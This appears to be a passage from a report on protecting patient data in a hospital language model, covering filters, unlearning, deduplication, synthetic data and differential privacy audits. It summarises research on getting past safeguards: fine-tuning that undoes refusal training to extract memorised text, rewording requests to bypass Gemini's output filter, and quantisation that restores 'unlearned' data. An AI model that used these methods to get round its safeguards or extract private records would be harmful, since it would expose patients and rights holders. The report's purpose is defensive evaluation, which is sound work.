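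Refusals are still useful against people who aren't trying hard. They also force some attackers to send hundreds or thousands of requests, which the hospital can notice if it limits how many questions each staff member may ask and investigates repeated refusals.

### Output filters

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocks every exact match with the training data. The model still leaked memorised information, because prompts with small changes in style, and sometimes even the original prompts, produced slightly different text that the filter let through. At the hospital, such a filter might block "diagnosed with HIV in 2019" and allow "HIV diagnosis, 2019". A filter that also blocked near matches would catch more rewordings, but it would block harmless answers too, because hospital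 letters share many stock phrases.

Google's filter stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro partway through some of Ahmed and colleagues' early runs. The researchers got around it by changing a setting and rewording their requests.

A filter can also leak information itself. Suppose the hospital's chatbot blocks any sentence that appears in the letters. A nurse could ask it to repeat "Jane Smith has HIV", and a blocked answer would confirm that one of the letters contains those words. In 2023, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this kind of filter to recover secret keys from the training data, even if the model hadn't memorised them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini's filter named the book it had matched. This does little harm when the match is a novel, but a similar message about a patient's letter would be a breach.

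Filters are more dependable for data in a fixed format. Software can recognise phone numbers and patient numbers and block all of them, whether or not they occur in the letters, so a blocked answer reveals nothing about what the letters contain.

### Fine-tuning can undo refusals

A model learns to refuse through training, so further training can undo the refusals. Some suppliers let customers do such training through a paid fine-tuning service. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used two attacks that undid the refusal training to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar models. One attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and recovered parts of *New York Times* articles.

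Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, a task that a supplier would probably consider harmless. They trained the models on some books, gave them summaries of excerpts from others, and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the longest copied run exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Their main claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

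Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the long runs are genuine but considers the 85–90% figure invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the studies by Ahmed and Nasr, makes these objections:

- The figure counts any run of five matching words, while the usual minimum is about 37.
- It pools matches from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains.
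- The summaries came from the test books, so a model could match short runs by rearranging names and phrases from its prompt.
- Nobody ran the procedure on control books published after the models' training.

Cooper also estimates that generating the text cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

Data in one version of the paper partly answer these objections. Models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors averaged 48.5% on the measure. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the matched text, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%, which is roughly 3% of an average book. In the most extreme case, however, these long runs covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Liu and colleagues also compared books with text the models had generated for unrelated books, and got an average of 11.1% by chance. This control doesn't address the problem with the summaries, because a summary of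 one book can't reveal the wording of another.

The study therefore shows that fine-tuning can bring back long memorised passages, but not that it can bring back most of a typical book. Its tests of Llama 3.1 405B suggest that the model memorised the passages before it was trained to follow instructions. Meta released the model both before and after this training, and the earlier version reproduced as many as 2,680 words of a book in a row. Instruction training suppressed most of the copying, and fine-tuning on Murakami restored much of it.

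### Email addresses that came back

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can also bring back personal details. They trained small models on names and email addresses from the energy company Enron, then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to extract. One model, GPT-2 Medium, still gave the right address for 42 of 100 test names. They then fine-tuned it on 50 of its own guesses, without giving it any real addresses, and the number rose to 63.

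A matched model that had never seen the 100 addresses got 13 right both before and after exactly the same changes to its weights, presumably because some work addresses are easy to guess from a name. The gain appeared only in the model that had seen the addresses, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply made that model better at guessing.

Recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. It was much weaker when the researchers used random pairings instead of names and addresses, so the method may not work for details such as phone numbers. The attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model and read its token probabilities. A doctor using the hospital's chatbot can't do this, but a contractor who receives a copy of the model can. The hospital should therefore treat permission to fine-tune a model as access to the letters it was trained on, and repeat its leakage tests after each round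 of fine-tuning.

### Unlearning

If a patient asks a hospital to delete their data, removing their letters from its files doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. The most reliable solution is to retrain the model without those letters, but this is expensive for a large model that took months to train. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the amount of retraining: split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. With 20 parts, deleting a record means retraining only one of the 20 models, although the combined system may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

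Retraining is much easier for the hospital, because its model was trained on the letters only during fine-tuning. It can discard the fine-tuned model, remove the patient's letters and fine-tune the original model again. It also has to look for the patient in other people's letters, such as those of relatives.

Many unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model to make the text it should forget less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. They usually also train the model on other text so that it remains useful. This is much faster than retraining a large model, but the information may still be in the weights even if the model is less likely to produce the text.

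Researchers have repeatedly recovered information after such adjustments:

- In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft adjusted a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books, which took about an hour of computing on one graphics chip. Adam Shostack then got it to mention Harry Potter repeatedly in fewer than a dozen trials.
- In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned adjusted models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which the fine-tuning had not included.
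- Also in 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to keep a model useful. On average, the adjusted models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, using four bits for each number, this rose to 83%.

The third result matters for a hospital because people often compress models this way to run them on cheaper computers. If the hospital did this, it could restore a patient's data without attacking the model.

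*Sleeping Secrets* reports a more favourable result. After the researchers used an unlearning method called NPO to suppress the email addresses, their fine-tuning attack recovered almost nothing extra. With moderate unlearning, asking the models directly still recovered 71.0% of the addresses, and the attack raised this to 71.3%. With stronger unlearning, the share was 32.0% both before and after the attack. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method would resist other attacks.

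To test an adjusted model, a supplier should compare it with one retrained without the deleted letters, since even the retrained model will guess some details correctly. If the adjusted model gets 30 of 100 diagnoses right and the retrained one gets 12, the adjusted model probably still holds information about some of the patients. The supplier should repeat the comparison after compressing both models and after fine-tuning them on other letters.

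Even retraining can create new leaks. In 2021, Min Chen and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model before and after a deletion can compare the two versions to work out whose record was removed. The hospital should withdraw the old version, and could process deletions in batches to make the comparison harder. In 2025, Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's details and retraining could make a model start memorising other people's details. A hospital that has retrained its model therefore needs to test it again for all patients, including those who didn't ask for their data to be deleted.

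Adjusting a model is still useful as a stopgap. If the hospital discovers that its chatbot is revealing a patient's diagnosis, it can suppress the diagnosis the same day and retrain the model later.

### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates from the training data is one of the best-supported defences, because models are much more likely to memorise repeated text. Katherine Lee and colleagues (2022) found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. A model trained on the original collection copied more than 1% of its unprompted output from long passages in the training data. Removing duplicates cut such copying about tenfold without making the model worse.

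In the same year, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that when a passage occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. Removing nine of the ten copies can therefore reduce leakage by much more than 90%.

But ordinary software for finding duplicates would miss much of the repetition in follow-up letters, because they often differ in a date or a dose. Igor Shilov and colleagues found that such a near-copy can contribute up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. The hospital could train on only one letter per patient, but this would remove much of its data along with most of the repetition. Even then, the model could memorise an unusual letter that was used only once in training, or a few times if training made several passes through the data.

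### Removing names

The hospital can also use software to replace names, dates and addresses with labels such as "[NAME]" before training. A model can't memorise a name that isn't in its training data, so this protects against more kinds of attack than a filter does. It also protects those details if someone steals the training files.

But the software misses some identifiers, as the Yale experiment showed. In 2017, Franck Dernoncourt and colleagues trained a program that found about 97% of the identifying words in one collection of medical notes and about 99% in another. If each of the hospital's 100,000 letters contains ten identifiers, a program that misses 1–3% of them would leave 10,000 to 30,000 in the training data. It would probably miss uncommon names and misspellings more often, because they are harder to recognise.

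A letter can identify someone even after software has removed every name. "A 34-year-old firefighter who lost a hand in last year's warehouse explosion" may describe only one person. Rui Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this by linking details that an attacker might already know to medical cases after software had removed the identifiers. They concluded that a commercial tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74% of the information. The tool is designed to find identifiers, so it isn't built to remove a combination of ordinary facts.

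To measure how identifiable patients remain, the hospital can give a tester the cleaned letters and a few facts about each of 200 patients, such as age, job and month of admission, then count how many patients the tester matches to the right letter. A low rate would support a claim that outsiders can't easily identify patients. But staff and relatives know much more about a patient, so the hospital should run a separate test using the kinds of facts they would know.

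### Synthetic data

A supplier may offer to train the hospital's model on synthetic letters, produced by a generator that was itself trained on real ones. The supplier can then truthfully say that the hospital's model was never trained on a real patient's letter. But the generator can still pass on what it memorised from the real letters, as Aerni and colleagues' attack on data-free distillation showed.

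Suppliers often support their privacy claims with a measure called distance to closest record. For each synthetic record, software finds the most similar real record in the training data and calculates how much they differ. It then does the same for real records that were not used to train the generator. If the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than these real records are, the supplier declares the synthetic records private.

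This test can detect a generator that copies its training data, but it misses subtler leaks. Suppose one patient in the region has a very rare disease, and the generator learned from that patient's record. It produces 12 synthetic patients with the same disease but different ages, postcodes and medical histories. None of the 12 is close to the real patient, so the data pass the test. But a neighbour who knows about the disease can infer from the 12 that the patient's record was in the training data. An average over thousands of records would hide even an almost exact copy among the 12.

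In *The DCR Delusion* (2025), Zexi Yao and colleagues tested several kinds of generator on tables of personal data. Many synthetic datasets that passed the distance test were highly vulnerable to membership inference, and the distances were almost no help in identifying which ones were at risk. Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro built an attack that used the privacy scores. They repeatedly requested synthetic data and checked its scores, and so reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the unusual records in the training data. The attack requires access to both the generator and the scores, so a supplier can block it by keeping the scores private, but the scores would still be a poor measure of leakage.

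Theresa Stadler and colleagues (2022) compared synthetic data with older methods of anonymising tables and found that it didn't offer a better balance between privacy and usefulness. It was also hard to predict which records a generator would expose. In 2025, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned language models on texts that included canaries, then gave an attacker only the synthetic text the models produced. The attacker identified which canaries had been in the training data significantly more accurately than by guessing.

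Synthetic data is useful when it doesn't need to reflect real patients closely. A hospital can use letters written from a template, rather than real records, to test its booking software or train new staff. If the synthetic letters have to preserve rare diseases and unusual combinations of symptoms, they are more likely to reveal something about the patients who had them, unless the generator was trained with a formal privacy guarantee.

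The hospital can test a generator by choosing 50 patients with unusual histories and training it 20 times, each time including a random half of them. An attacker who knows the 50 histories then guesses from each set of synthetic letters which patients the generator learned from. Of the 1,000 guesses, about 500 would be right by chance. If 700 are right, the synthetic letters are leaking information about these patients, however different the letters are from the real ones.

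## Differential privacy and how to check it

Differential privacy acts during training and limits how much any one of the hospital's letters can change the finished model, whereas refusals and filters act on a model that has already learned from the letters. A theorem guarantees this limit, but only if the training software does what the theorem assumes.

### The definition

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on all 100,000 letters, then starts again without one letter about a patient called Jane Smith. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. Now pick something that might be true of the finished model, for instance that it completes "Jane Smith's phone number is" correctly. Training is differentially private if leaving out the letter barely changes the chance of this:

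Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ

*D* and *D*′ are two sets of letters that differ by one letter, *M* is the training procedure, and *S* is any set of possible models, such as those that can output the phone number. The inequality must hold for every *S* and every pair *D* and *D*′, including when *D* and *D*′ are swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two chances. The ratio can be at most 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and almost 3,000 when ε is 8. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. Suppose an attacker has one guess at Jane's seven-digit number and, without her letter, a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. With the letter and an ε of 2, the chance is at most 7.4 in 10 million, plus δ. A δ of 1 in 10 billion hardly changes this limit, but a δ of 1 in 100,000 raises it to about 107 in 10 million.

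Delta should be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one of the 100,000 letters at random would satisfy the definition with an ε of 0 and a δ of 1 in 100,000. Yet *DP-OPD* (2026), a study of private training for small language models, sets δ to exactly one divided by the number of records and calls this standard practice. Training with random noise doesn't publish whole letters like this, but a reader can't tell that from δ alone.

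The inequality must hold for every pair of datasets, so a supplier can't meet it by protecting patients only on average. A patient with a very unusual history gets the same guarantee as everyone else.

Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from revealing things about a person that follow from other people's data. The warfarin attack, which inferred a patient's gene from their dose, would still work on a differentially private model. Near and Darais (2023) explain in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that NIST has since replaced, that any harm to a person from a differentially private analysis could also have happened if they had not contributed their data.

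### Training step by step

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in a few places. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Sample a batch. The program includes each letter with a small probability *q*, independently of the others. This is called Poisson sampling, and it means that a letter may appear in several batches or in none.
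2. Clip each gradient. For each letter in the batch, the program calculates how the weights should change. If this gradient is longer than a limit *C*, the program shortens it to *C*. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add noise. The program averages the clipped gradients and adds a random number from a bell curve to each component.
4. Update the weights by taking a small step in the resulting direction.
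5. Account for the loss. Every step reveals a little about the letters, so a separate program, the privacy accountant, works out the total ε and δ for the whole run.

In symbols, one update to the weights θ is

θ ← θ − η × [(1/|*B*|) × Σ clip(*g*) + noise], where clip(*g*) = *g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖)

*B* is the batch, *g* is one letter's gradient, ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length and η is the step size. Clipping limits how much one letter can contribute, and the noise hides contributions up to that limit.

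The ε that can be proved for a training run depends heavily on how it is calculated. According to Nasr and colleagues, adding up the epsilons of all the steps gives a total far above 10,000 for an accurate model, which guarantees nothing. With a tighter analysis, the same run has a proven ε below 10, because an attacker is very unlikely to get the most revealing outcome at every step.

Large batches help because the noise has to hide only one letter, however many are in the batch. If the program adds noise of size 1 to the sum of the gradients, the noise in the average is 0.01 for a batch of 100 and 0.001 for a batch of 1,000. Differential privacy therefore suits a technology company with billions of documents better than a hospital with 100,000 letters.

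### What epsilon buys

For any membership test, however clever,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the definition in the other direction gives a second limit, which is that the test must miss at least (1 − δ − false-positive rate) ÷ e^ε of the members. The second column of this table shows the stricter of the two limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a δ of 0.00001.

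| ε | Most members any test could catch | Most it could catch if the guarantee comes from bell-curve noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 8% |

A hospital should ask for a claim such as "a member of staff can detect a patient's letter at most 1% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%." An ε of 2 would be enough to prove this, as would any ε up to about 2.3, provided δ is small.

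At an ε of 8, the formula allows almost anything. The third column shows that this can be too pessimistic, because procedures with the same ε and δ can leak different amounts and the formula has to cover the worst of them. DP-SGD uses bell-curve noise, which leaks less than the worst case. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful* that reporting only ε and δ can therefore mislead people, and they propose reporting a single number, μ, instead. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, a μ of 1 means that detecting membership is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number came from when their centres are one standard deviation apart. An ε of 8 in the table corresponds to a μ of about 1.7.

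The third column is only approximate for real training runs, because sampling changes the shape of the leakage. Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of possible attack rates when μ describes it poorly. If a supplier publishes only an ε of 8, the hospital can rely only on the second column.

Epsilon also limits how much an attacker can learn from a membership test that identifies someone as part of a model's training data. If 1% of people in a region are patients of the HIV clinic, a positive membership test against a model with an ε of 2 could raise the chance that someone is a patient to at most about 7%, ignoring δ. With an ε of 8, the limit is about 97%.

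### VaultGemma

The largest published test of the method on a language model is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD, whereas most private language models start from an ordinary model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 in 10 billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

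Training VaultGemma took 2,048 of Google's AI chips and batches of about 518,000 sequences, several times the number of letters the hospital has. The main advice to others in *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, is to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

The team ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma with about a million training passages and found no memorisation, even when near-matches counted. All the ordinary Gemma models had detectable memorisation. A model that predicts text badly would also reproduce less of it, so part of the improvement may come from VaultGemma's weaker performance. But the result is consistent with the guarantee, which doesn't depend on the choice of prompts.

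The loss of ability was large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, questions about facts | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |

Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma with ordinary models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's training data and older recipe.

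Nobody appears to have published a larger language model trained this way since. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale, but focused on fine-tuning ordinary Gemma models on a company's own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) takes the same approach with a model that suggests code.

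Private fine-tuning is also the realistic choice for the hospital, but it protects only the letters. If the original model memorised someone's details from the web, those details remain in its weights. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Private models and false facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues reported in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) that private training also makes models state more false facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 about science and 124 about AI written after the model's original training data ended. They gave the model the titles of these newer articles and asked it to write them. Another language model split each result into single claims and checked them against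 the real article.

| Fine-tuning | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Private fine-tuning at an ε of 8 added no measurable knowledge of AI products that were unfamiliar to the original model, though the fine-tuned model still wrote confidently about them. The differences are a few percentage points, and the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and private fine-tuning at an ε of 16 was not clearly significant on AI articles. People who checked 30 titles found a larger gap. In the better articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The automatic checker often disagreed with people about whether the source supported a claim, so the exact percentages are less certain than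 the direction of the difference.

VaultGemma showed the same weakness. On science articles, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data predates the articles. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%, so the training data doesn't explain the gap.

Ramesh and colleagues think the noise causes this by flattening the model's predictions, so that some of the probability the model would have given to the right word goes to wrong ones. They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, repeating some more often than others. At an ε of 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data, and at an ε of 13 or less it learned none. A larger dataset would allow larger batches and probably lower these thresholds, but rare facts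 would still be the hardest to learn.

This is partly what differential privacy is for. A model can't learn a drug interaction from a single letter while remaining almost unaffected by that letter. But the hospital needs the model to omit information it lacks or mark it as missing, and the private models gave false information instead.

The hospital can reduce the danger by using private fine-tuning only for vocabulary and style, and having the chatbot look up facts in current records. Private fine-tuning did not significantly damage GPT-J's existing knowledge, which supports this approach. The hospital should also test factual accuracy directly, because the private models often predicted the real articles better than the ordinary model did but made more factual errors in the articles they generated.

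### What counts as one record

An ε of 2 means little unless the supplier states the unit of data it protects. This unit is what *D* and *D*′ differ by in the definition, and it could be one sequence of tokens, one letter or one patient. Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if they protect different units.

VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google sampled some documents into the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. If *k* sequences contain the same information, the standard group bound weakens the guarantee to

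ε′ = *k*ε and δ′ = δ × (e^(*k*ε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

With seven copies, ε rises from 2 to 14 and δ from about 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 50,000. At an ε of 14, the limit on membership tests is practically meaningless. For most of its sources, Google sampled documents fewer than three times, and two copies give an ε of 4. A long document also fills several sequences, which weakens its protection even if it appears only once.

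These are upper limits on the leakage, and the model's clean result on the memorisation test suggests that the real leakage is much smaller. But an ε of 2 is not a proven limit for a whole document, let alone for a person whose details appear on many web pages. Sinha and McKenna say that the model can generally supply a fact if many training sequences contain information about it.

If the hospital's guarantee protected each letter with an ε of 2, a patient with 20 letters would get an ε of 40. Patients with long illnesses tend to have the most letters and the most to keep private, so the hospital should ask for a guarantee that protects each patient rather than each letter. The training program would then sample patients instead of letters, combine the gradients from all of a patient's letters and clip the total. Sinha and McKenna also recommend protecting users rather than sequences when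 it's clear which data belong to whom.

Even this would miss some information. A letter about Jane Smith's daughter may mention Jane's breast cancer, and the program would count the letter as the daughter's data.

The supplier should also state whether the two datasets differ by one added or removed record, or by one replaced record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so achieving the same ε with replacement requires roughly twice as much noise.

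### Private synthetic data

Differential privacy is immune to post-processing. Once a model has been trained with differential privacy, nothing anyone does with the model can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the original data.

*DP-OPD* describes a method that Flemings and Annavaram published in 2024 for making small models from large ones. A hospital can also use it to share synthetic letters. A developer trains a large "teacher" model on the real text with DP-SGD and uses it to generate synthetic text. The developer then trains a small "student" model on the synthetic text in the ordinary way, which causes no further privacy loss. In the experiments, the teacher had 774 million parameters, the student had 82 million, and ε was 2.

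The hospital could have the teacher write a million letters and publish them all under the same guarantee as the teacher itself. That guarantee is much better evidence of privacy than a measurement of how far each synthetic letter is from the nearest real one. Such measurements can even break the guarantee, because publishing the scores, or discarding letters that look too similar to real ones, makes the result depend on the real letters in a way the guarantee doesn't cover. Starting each synthetic letter with a few lines from a real one would have the same effect.

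Private synthetic letters also contain the teacher model's errors. If the teacher generates a false link between a drug and a side effect, the student model will learn it. A rare disease that appears in only one patient's letters should almost disappear from the synthetic ones, so researchers studying that disease need controlled access to the real records.

### Auditing with canaries

A hospital can't see from the outside whether a supplier's program really adds the noise it promises. But it can have an auditor attack the program and work backwards from the results, because no attack should beat the limits that follow from ε and δ:

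1. The auditor writes a canary, such as a letter about an invented patient with a very unusual combination of diagnoses.
2. The auditor trains the model many times, with the canary in half of the runs.
3. For each model, the auditor measures how well it predicts the canary and guesses whether it trained on it.
4. The auditor counts the false positives and false negatives, then takes the upper end of the confidence interval for each rate. These two numbers are ᾱ and β̄.

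The true ε is then, with the chosen confidence, at least

the largest of ln((1 − ᾱ − δ) ÷ β̄), ln((1 − β̄ − δ) ÷ ᾱ) and 0

Suppose the false-positive rate is at most 5%, the false-negative rate is at most 50%, and δ is negligible. The first expression gives ln(0.95 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.6, and the second gives ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.3. The audit would refute a supplier's claim of an ε of 1, even though the attack missed up to half of the cases.

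A low result doesn't confirm a claim, partly because the number of runs limits how high the result can be. If the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without and makes no mistakes, the formula still gives only about 5.6 at 95% confidence. A program with no protection would therefore pass this audit if the supplier had claimed an ε of 6.

Nasr and colleagues reduced the number of training runs an audit needs. Their auditor watches every update during training, adds a canary gradient to some of them and checks whether it can be detected despite the noise, so one run provides thousands of observations. Because the noise follows a bell curve, they can also calculate the chance of rare outcomes that never occurred in the test. With two runs, they could measure leakage close to the claimed limit. For an image model with a claimed ε of 8, one version of their method found an ε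 of at least 7.1.

From 2,000 finished models alone, the researchers measured a leakage of only about 1.6 for the same kind of image model with a claimed ε of 8. On other models and data, the figure was much lower. This gap helps explain how Aerni and colleagues' version of DP-SGD could resist attacks well even though its formal guarantee was meaningless. It also matters for choosing a test. In federated learning, the central server sees each update, so the higher figure applies. A nurse who can only question the finished chatbot will probably learn less, though no theorem guarantees this.

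The published figures are slightly biased because auditors commonly choose the threshold between "trained on it" and "not trained on it" from the same runs they use to measure the errors. A stricter audit would choose the threshold on separate runs.

### Shuffled batches

The accountant's calculation assumes Poisson sampling. Many programs instead shuffle the data, cut it into batches of equal size and go through them in order, because this is faster. Developers often still report the ε calculated for Poisson sampling.

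The difference matters because much of the protection comes from an attacker not knowing which batches contain a letter. VaultGemma's noise was only 0.61 times the largest contribution a single sequence could make, but each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch. With shuffling, every letter appears exactly once in each pass, so an attacker who knows everything else in the data can look for the one batch that stands out.

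Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the effect by auditing simplified versions of 101 combinations of settings from two published studies of private training, one on images and one on language. About two-thirds leaked substantially more than the Poisson calculation allows. They then audited real training runs and two careless ways of shuffling.

| What they audited | Claimed ε | Measured ε, at least |
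|---|---|---|
| Published settings for a language task (MNLI) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Published settings for an image task (CIFAR-10) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| A small image model, batches of 100 | 1.0 | 3.46 |
| The same model, batches of 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Shuffling only within blocks of 1,000 records | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Cutting the data into batches first, then shuffling the batches | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The largest gap in the published settings was about four times the claim, and the careless variants leaked up to ten times as much as proper shuffling. The figure of 0.96 doesn't show that training with large batches is safe, because Annamalai and colleagues had a million observations for it and suspect that about a billion would have revealed more.

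All these measurements assume a powerful attacker. In the first two rows and the last, the attacker controls the gradient of every record in the dataset, which would ruin a real model. In the others, the attacker sees every update and plants one gradient in each batch. When Annamalai and colleagues allowed only one planted record, the measured leakage stayed below the claim. Shuffling alone is therefore unlikely to harm a patient if outsiders see only the finished chatbot. But a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold against the most powerful attacker, so a supplier that reports an ε of 3 for a procedure that leaks 12.73 has made a false claim.

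Developers can easily cut the data into batches before shuffling by accident. In public code, Annamalai and colleagues found about 290 files that did this and 10,800 that used the correct order. Those files were for ordinary training, where the mistake is harmless, but developers often build private training on top of such code. VaultGemma avoids the problem with a form of Poisson sampling that pads or trims each batch to a fixed size, and its privacy accounting allows for the padding and trimming.

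### Bugs

Even with the right sampling, one misplaced line of code can remove the protection without any visible sign, because the model still trains and answers questions. Nasr and colleagues planted three realistic bugs in a program that claimed an ε of 1.27.

The first bug clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient. Suppose a batch contains 99 ordinary letters with tiny gradients and one unusual letter with a gradient of length 500. If the program clips each gradient before averaging, the unusual letter's gradient shrinks to length 1 and contributes at most 0.01 to the average. If it averages first, the average has a length of about 5, which the program clips to 1, and nearly all of that comes from the unusual letter. The noise is then about 100 times too small to hide it. Older audits measured an ε below 10, which made a completely broken program look partly private,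 while the new audit measured an ε above 35.

The second bug reused random numbers. If a program adds the same noise to two sets of weights, an attacker can remove the noise by subtracting one from the other. A similar mistake had appeared in an official example of private training for JAX, Google's machine learning software. Two of the older audit methods missed this bug.

The third bug added too little noise, which can easily happen when several machines share the work and each adds its own noise. The new method detected the bug when the true ε was 1.57 instead of 1.27, while the older methods still failed to detect it at 2.17.

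Nasr and colleagues also tested clipping without noise, which some researchers had thought might offer some privacy. With a clipping limit of 1, the leakage was at least 26.8, and with a limit of 10 it was close to the highest value the test could measure. A supplier that says it "clips gradients" has therefore not guaranteed any privacy.

Near and Darais compare writing differential privacy software to writing encryption software and advise developers to use existing libraries where possible. That is sensible, but the libraries have bugs too. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus and SmartNoise, and found 13 violations of their privacy guarantees.

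Their method takes much less computation than training thousands of models. They run the program on one dataset and record every noisy result. Then they run it on a dataset that differs by one record, but feed in the recorded results instead of calculating new ones. Anything meant to depend only on the noisy results should be identical in both runs. If something differs, private data has leaked without passing through a noise step. The method also measures how much the one record changed the input to each noise step and compares this with the limit assumed in the program. It requires access to the code, so the hospital would have to ask the supplier or an independent auditor to run it.

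Some libraries now include auditing tools. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) presents the library that Google used for VaultGemma. The library can plant canaries and measure leakage at each step.

### Reading a supplier's guarantee

In March 2025, NIST published its final guidance on such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST gives the example of a supplier who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, and says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. In the guidance, NIST doesn't recommend one value of ε for every purpose. Gary Howarth, a co-author, says there is "no simple answer" to the balance between privacy and usefulness. He also says that small groups may need more noise because they stand out. At the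 hospital, these groups would include patients with rare diseases.

The 2023 draft described the guidance as a first step towards standards and certification. Until those exist, the hospital has to ask for the details itself. A claim it could check might read:

"We fine-tuned this version of the model on your 100,000 letters with DP-SGD and Poisson sampling. All the letters about one patient count as one record. For adding or removing one patient, ε is 2 and δ is 1 in 10 million, including the runs we used to choose the settings. An independent auditor who saw every update measured an ε of at least 1.7."

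The remark about settings matters because a supplier may train ten versions on the letters and deliver the best, and all ten count toward the total privacy loss. If the audit measures a value just below the claim, the hospital can tell that the auditor used a strong attack. A value of 0.1 could mean either that the model is very private or that the attack was weak.

The claim covers only what someone can learn from the trained model. Near and Darais note that a leak of the raw data cancels the guarantee for that dataset, so the hospital still has to protect the original letters and any copy it gave the supplier for training.

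## What regulators and courts require suppliers to show

A supplier can break the law with a security claim even if no data leaks. In the United States, a company must have evidence for an advertising claim before making it. In the European Union, a company that uses personal data must be able to prove that it protects the data properly. Neither rule sets a maximum leakage rate, so regulators judge the evidence case by case.

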